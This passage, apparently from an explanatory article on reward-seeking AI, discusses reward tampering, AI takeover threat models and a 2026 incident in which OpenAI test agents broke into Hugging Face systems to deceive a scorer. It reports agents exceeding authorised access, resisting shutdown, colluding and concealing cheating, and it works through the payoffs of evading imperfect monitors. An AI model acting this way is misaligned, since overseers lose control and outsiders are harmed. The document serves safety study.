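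GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, was even less consistent. When the preferences were in the user's message, it leaned toward the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another. When the researchers added a line naming the task "subtle_bug", which tends to make models think about whether they are in a test, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some of its reasoning, it treated the grader's stated preference as a possible trap.

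Implanted beliefs and activations cannot yet show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. An honest test might, because only a model that wants approval for its own sake would have a clear reason to accept the offer. A model protecting another goal might refuse because it wants to avoid being retrained, but its refusal would look the same as one from a model that only wanted to finish its task.

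## How dangerous a reward-seeking system would be: the arguments and the evidence

Suppose a model accepts an honest offer to set its own reward and enters the highest number it can. Some people think it would then be harmless, because it could gain no more reward. Others expect it to resist anyone who might change the number back.

### After the reward reaches its maximum

One argument is that a reward-seeking system would be useless but safe. Once it has set its reward to the largest number its software can store, it cannot get any more, so it has no reason to act on the world again. The *AIXIjs* agent behaved this way in its maze after it modified its sensors.

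Nothing in that maze could undo the change. Outside a maze, someone could repair the sensor or switch the agent off. Because reward arrives one step at a time, an agent receiving the maximum reward now could still lose it later. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent had a delusion box but could still lose its code, and it behaved like an agent whose only goal was survival.

Suppose an agent that controls its own reward receives 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99. If nobody can interfere, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step that someone will switch it off for good, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. Removing the risk would raise its return by about 9, so the agent would go without reward for up to eight steps to do so. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same risk lowers the return only from 10 to 9.91. Giving up even one step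 of reward would lower it more, so this agent would accept the risk.

A defender of the harmless view can answer that the agent might overwrite not only its reward but also the calculation it uses to predict future reward, so that the prediction is always the maximum. No threat could then lower the prediction, and the agent would have no reason to defend itself. Eurisko ended up in a similar state when it changed its own standards and sat idle overnight.

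An agent that broke its own planner could become harmless, but an agent that plans has to choose that change while its planner still works. If it compares plans by the reward it expects to receive, it will rate breaking the planner below keeping it and guarding the reward signal. A system that stumbled on such a change by trial and error could still end up harmless.

### From tampering to conflict

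Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would tamper with its reward even if its designers meant the reward only as information about its goal. They considered an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. The agent learns from a large reward that something about the world satisfied its designers, and it has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

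An imaginary box illustrates the problem. It displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and the number is always right. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward equals the number on the box, which is what its designers hope it will believe, or that its reward equals the number the camera reads. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the camera has a clear view.

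The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. The reward would be 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, and the agent gets 1.

This test is worth running even for an agent that doubts the second hypothesis. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.3 per step gives a return of 30, and a reward of 1 per step gives 100. If the agent thinks the second hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true, the test has an expected gain of 0.01 × 70 = 0.7. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent loses at most 0.3 by spending one step on the test.

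Once the agent knows that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it will try to keep the paper showing a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People might take the paper away, so the agent has a reason to stop them. It could also protect the camera against power cuts, wear and accidents, and each precaution uses energy and materials that people need for other things, such as growing food. The agent has no other use for these resources, so it could come into conflict with people over them without being hostile.

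But further precautions quickly become less valuable. In the earlier example, cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million per step raises the return from 91 to 99.99. Reducing the risk further could add less than 0.01. An agent that pursues only reward would still take that gain if doing so had no downside, but a small loss of reward or a small chance of losing the conflict would outweigh it.

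The argument depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent plans far ahead to get as much reward as it can. | Training may not produce such an agent, or may produce one that cares only about its current episode. |
| It can work out that its reward follows the camera. | A simple agent may have no concept of a camera, though a language model does. |
| It has no strong initial preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. | Its design or training might supply one. |
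| Testing the hypotheses costs little, and the agent sees that this is worthwhile. | The agent might suspect a trap or expect a penalty. |
| Some available action would give it lasting control of its reward. | Engineers might put the reward process out of its reach. |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it. | People may notice the problem while the agent is still weak. |

Turner rejects the first assumption, arguing that reward need not become an agent's goal. De Font-Reaulx's proposal conflicts with the third, because an agent that treated reward as evidence of value would regard the 1 on the paper as a misleading reading. Cohen and colleagues are right that rewards alone cannot teach an agent to do this, since both hypotheses fit every reward it received before the test. Any preference between the hypotheses would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's initial beliefs or other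 parts of its training.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people and quantilisation, and set out their main concerns about each.

### Reward-seekers with smaller goals

A trained model might seek reward without planning far ahead. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for any model that aims to do well in the process that selects it, and distinguishes three main kinds.

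| Kind | What it wants | What affects the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward on the episode | The highest reward for the episode it is in | It would have to gain control before the episode ended. |
| Seeks return on the action | The highest return for the single action it is taking | One action is hardly ever enough to seize control. |
| Seeks influence in deployment | To be the system that does the work after training, even if this costs it reward | It has a reason to hide its faults, because they might keep it from being used. |

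If a model receives a single reward at the end of each episode, the first two kinds behave identically, so training cannot favour one over the other. Developers might be able to produce the second kind deliberately with MONA, which credits each action separately.

An episode here means all the actions that share a reward, which may span more or less than one conversation. A model that receives its reward after building one piece of software has little time to overpower anyone. If it treats its whole period of use as one episode, seizing control becomes a more plausible way to increase its reward.

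Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives three reasons why fitness-seeking models would be safer than schemers. Many would be easy to satisfy, because developers can give a model a high reward using almost no resources. They would also be selfish, so a copy seeking reward on its own episode would readily report another copy if doing so earned it reward. Finally, they would be noticeable, because a model that cares only about the present episode cannot wait for a better chance to misbehave in a later one.

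Noticing that a model is misaligned doesn't solve the problem. A developer with close competitors can use the model anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind. Redwood Research worries that training against the warning signs would produce models that seek influence, or reward-seekers that no longer believe honest offers.

### Four routes to harm

In the first route Redwood Research describes, a fitness-seeker does work that only looks good, trying hard where someone might check and neglecting the rest. This matters most if developers rely on AI to make later AI safe, because safety research is hard to check, whereas developers can often tell quickly whether an experiment has made a model more capable. AI labour could then speed up capabilities more than safety, while the safety work looked sound. A model may also do poor work without being a fitness-seeker, because it lacks skills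 that training never tested.

The second route is a change of motive during use. It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do if it became convinced that nobody would reward it. It might act as if it were still in training, fall back on other motives, or start to reflect on what it wants. If one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it could spread the goal to other copies through shared files or memory. Vaid's experiments showed that agents can copy cheating from a shared record, but did not test whether they can also adopt goals this way.

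Other people or AIs could also manipulate a fitness-seeker. If developers can satisfy it with few resources, so can their opponents. An ambitious AI might promise reward to any copy of the fitness-seeker that helped it take over, and the promise would be believable because keeping it would take so few resources. Redwood Research considers it plausible but quite uncertain that a model would even help an opponent who had never contacted it, expecting whoever ended up in power to reward their helpers.

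The last route is Cohen's, in which the model seizes control because that is the most reliable way to get reward. Redwood Research shares some of the doubt that seeking reward on one episode would lead a model to take over the world. But for a sufficiently capable model, force might be more reliable than depending on people who could change their minds. A less capable model might start unauthorised copies of itself to work without supervision, and would then have a reason to hide what it had done.

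Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative. Producing work that only looks good requires the least ability, and current models already hardcode tests and play down problems in their work. Seizing control would require much greater abilities than small experiments can test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two models could break into software, with some safeguards turned off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. Each task named a vulnerability that the agent had to use to retrieve a flag.

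According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet on 8 July through an internal service for installing software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, obtained credentials for other systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests four days later.

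OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerabilities it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The misbehaviour was noticeable, as Redwood Research would expect, but noticing it did not prevent the attack.

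METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not just submit the flags, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed at once. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how it worked.

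METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model labeled these motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack.

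The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another decided that the activity was malicious and refused to join, but this was rare.

One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". The attack shows that AI agents can harm outsiders while trying to pass a test. It is weaker evidence that such agents would try to take power from people, because the reported motives centred on passing the test and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers as well as automatic graders.

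### Did the agents want reward?

Meinke interprets the attack as reward-seeking that generalised badly. Training had surely never rewarded the models for hacking Hugging Face, so he thinks they worked out this plan from a desire for high reward.

The imaginary check is good evidence for his reading. A model with only a habit of grabbing flags would have submitted them as soon as it could. These agents held back because of what they believed the scorer would accept, as a reward-seeker would. Many had also concluded that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway, so wanting to complete the task doesn't fully explain their behavior.

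OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests another cause. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, for which it received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and training also reinforced improvised communication between agents. Habits that training had rewarded may therefore explain more of the attack than Meinke's account suggests, although they do not explain the effort to deceive a scorer on their own.

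Impossible tasks and long working times increased agents' use of the message board. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join it.

The agents' willingness to help one another fits poorly with purely selfish reward-seeking. Some volunteered for experiments that would likely ruin their own attempt but might give the others useful information. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR notes that the models had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of this. Whatever the reason,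 developers cannot rely on selfishness to stop copies of a model from working together.

Unclear instructions can also cause cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents did coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of seven models cheated, in 88 percent of the relevant episodes. When the researchers added a sentence stating which instruction had priority, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes. Unclear instructions explain the attack less well, because agents in ExploitGym were told to use only the specified vulnerability and that other methods would fail.

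Different instructions might still have prevented much of this behavior. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. The models' motive remains unclear, because a reward-seeker might also take such instructions as a sign of what the grader will reward.

Meinke goes further and says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The measurements of o3 support this for one model's training. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat them with Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The method needs a lot of adjustment, so this is weak evidence about Olmo, but it is a reason not to generalise from o3 to every model.

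### When breaking a rule pays

A model can learn to break rules when doing so earns reward, whether or not it wants reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for completing its mission and a penalty of 15 for a detected violation. If it follows the rules, it succeeds 20 percent of the time, for an average of 2. If it breaks them, it succeeds 90 percent of the time and the monitor catches it 30 percent of the time, for an average of 9 − 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, so training will favour breaking the rules.

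If the agent then gets better at evading the monitor and the detection rate falls to 10 percent, breaking the rules yields an average reward of 7.5. Baum points out that more training can therefore make an agent less safe. Obeying the rules would yield a higher average reward only if the monitor caught more than 47 percent of violations, or more than 60 percent if the agent couldn't complete the mission honestly.

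Baum argues that these incentives encourage agents to treat safety rules as obstacles. An agent told not to leave its test environment could take this as evidence that its developers would object to any break-in, or only as a description of what the monitor looks for. The second interpretation earns more reward. Training agents to respect rules may not correct this, because an agent that can tell such training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect the rules only during that training.

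The same incentives favour motivated reasoning, in which an agent finds excuses for what it is inclined to do. Even if nobody scores the reasoning, training can strengthen thoughts that lead the agent to break a rule when doing so earns a high reward. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that, as training went on, language models increasingly used such reasoning to justify behaviour that contradicted the written principles they were supposed to follow. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the reasoning was genuine.

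These incentives affect only models that try violations in training, but OpenAI's agents did try them, and some of them paid.

### Changing what pays

A larger penalty may only teach an agent to hide its cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares the payoffs from open and concealed cheating:

open cheating = v(1 − p × d₀) − k

concealed cheating = v(1 − p × d₁) − c − k

Here v is the reward for a successful cheat, p is the chance that a detected cheat loses that reward, and d₀ and d₁ are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating. Cheating requires effort k from the agent, and concealment requires a further c.

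Suppose the reward for a successful cheat (v) is 1, the effort of cheating (k) is 0.05, and the extra effort of concealing it (c) is 0.1. Without a penalty, open cheating yields a net 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.85, so the agent has no reason to hide. Now suppose detected cheats always lose their reward, and the developers detect 80 percent of open cheating but only 20 percent of concealed cheating. Open cheating then yields 0.15 and concealed cheating 0.65. If honest work earns 1 and takes 0.2 in effort, it yields 0.8, so the penalty makes honest work the best choice on tasks the agent can solve. On an impossible task, giving up yields nothing, so concealed cheating is the best choice.

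Hochberg considers rewarding an agent for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task. In this example, the reward would have to be above 0.65, or the agent would do better by cheating and concealing it, and below 0.8, or the agent would also give up on tasks it could solve. As concealment takes less effort and becomes harder to detect, the lower limit approaches the full reward for the task, and developers would have to check whether tasks reported as impossible really were.

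Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of crime. Rare checks can deter misconduct if the penalty is large enough, the evidence survives and the agent cannot predict the checks. If an agent can erase the evidence, developers have to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from misconduct, for example by giving it credit for stopping. The ExploitGym agents worked hard on ways to falsify their records, so a heavier penalty might only have made them work harder at it.

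Reward-seekers may respond to better incentives quickly, because they mainly need to learn what now earns reward. Redwood Research suggests giving them more accurate rewards for work such as safety research, especially late in training. If a model trusted its developers, an honest description of a new reward might change its behaviour without further training. Developers could also reward work according to its long-term results. If a model cares only about the near future, they could reward it sooner, based on a forecast of those results.

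Another proposal is to satisfy the model in advance. Suppose developers guarantee it 95 percent of the maximum reward as long as it appears to cooperate, while an attempt to seize control has a 90 percent chance of bringing the full reward and otherwise brings nothing. The attempt would then bring 90 percent of the maximum on average, so a model that wants only reward would cooperate. If it also cares about its task, it might do better work once its score is no longer at stake. But a model that is sure of its reward may have little reason to work well, and one with a larger ambition would not be satisfied. Redwood Research does not expect this approach to keep working as models become more capable.

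Developers can also make fitness-seeking less likely by rewarding work more accurately throughout training or by using inoculation prompting. A deal or a description of rewards works only if the model believes it. Redwood Research expects that models that can learn from experience during use would discover false promises and stop trusting later ones.
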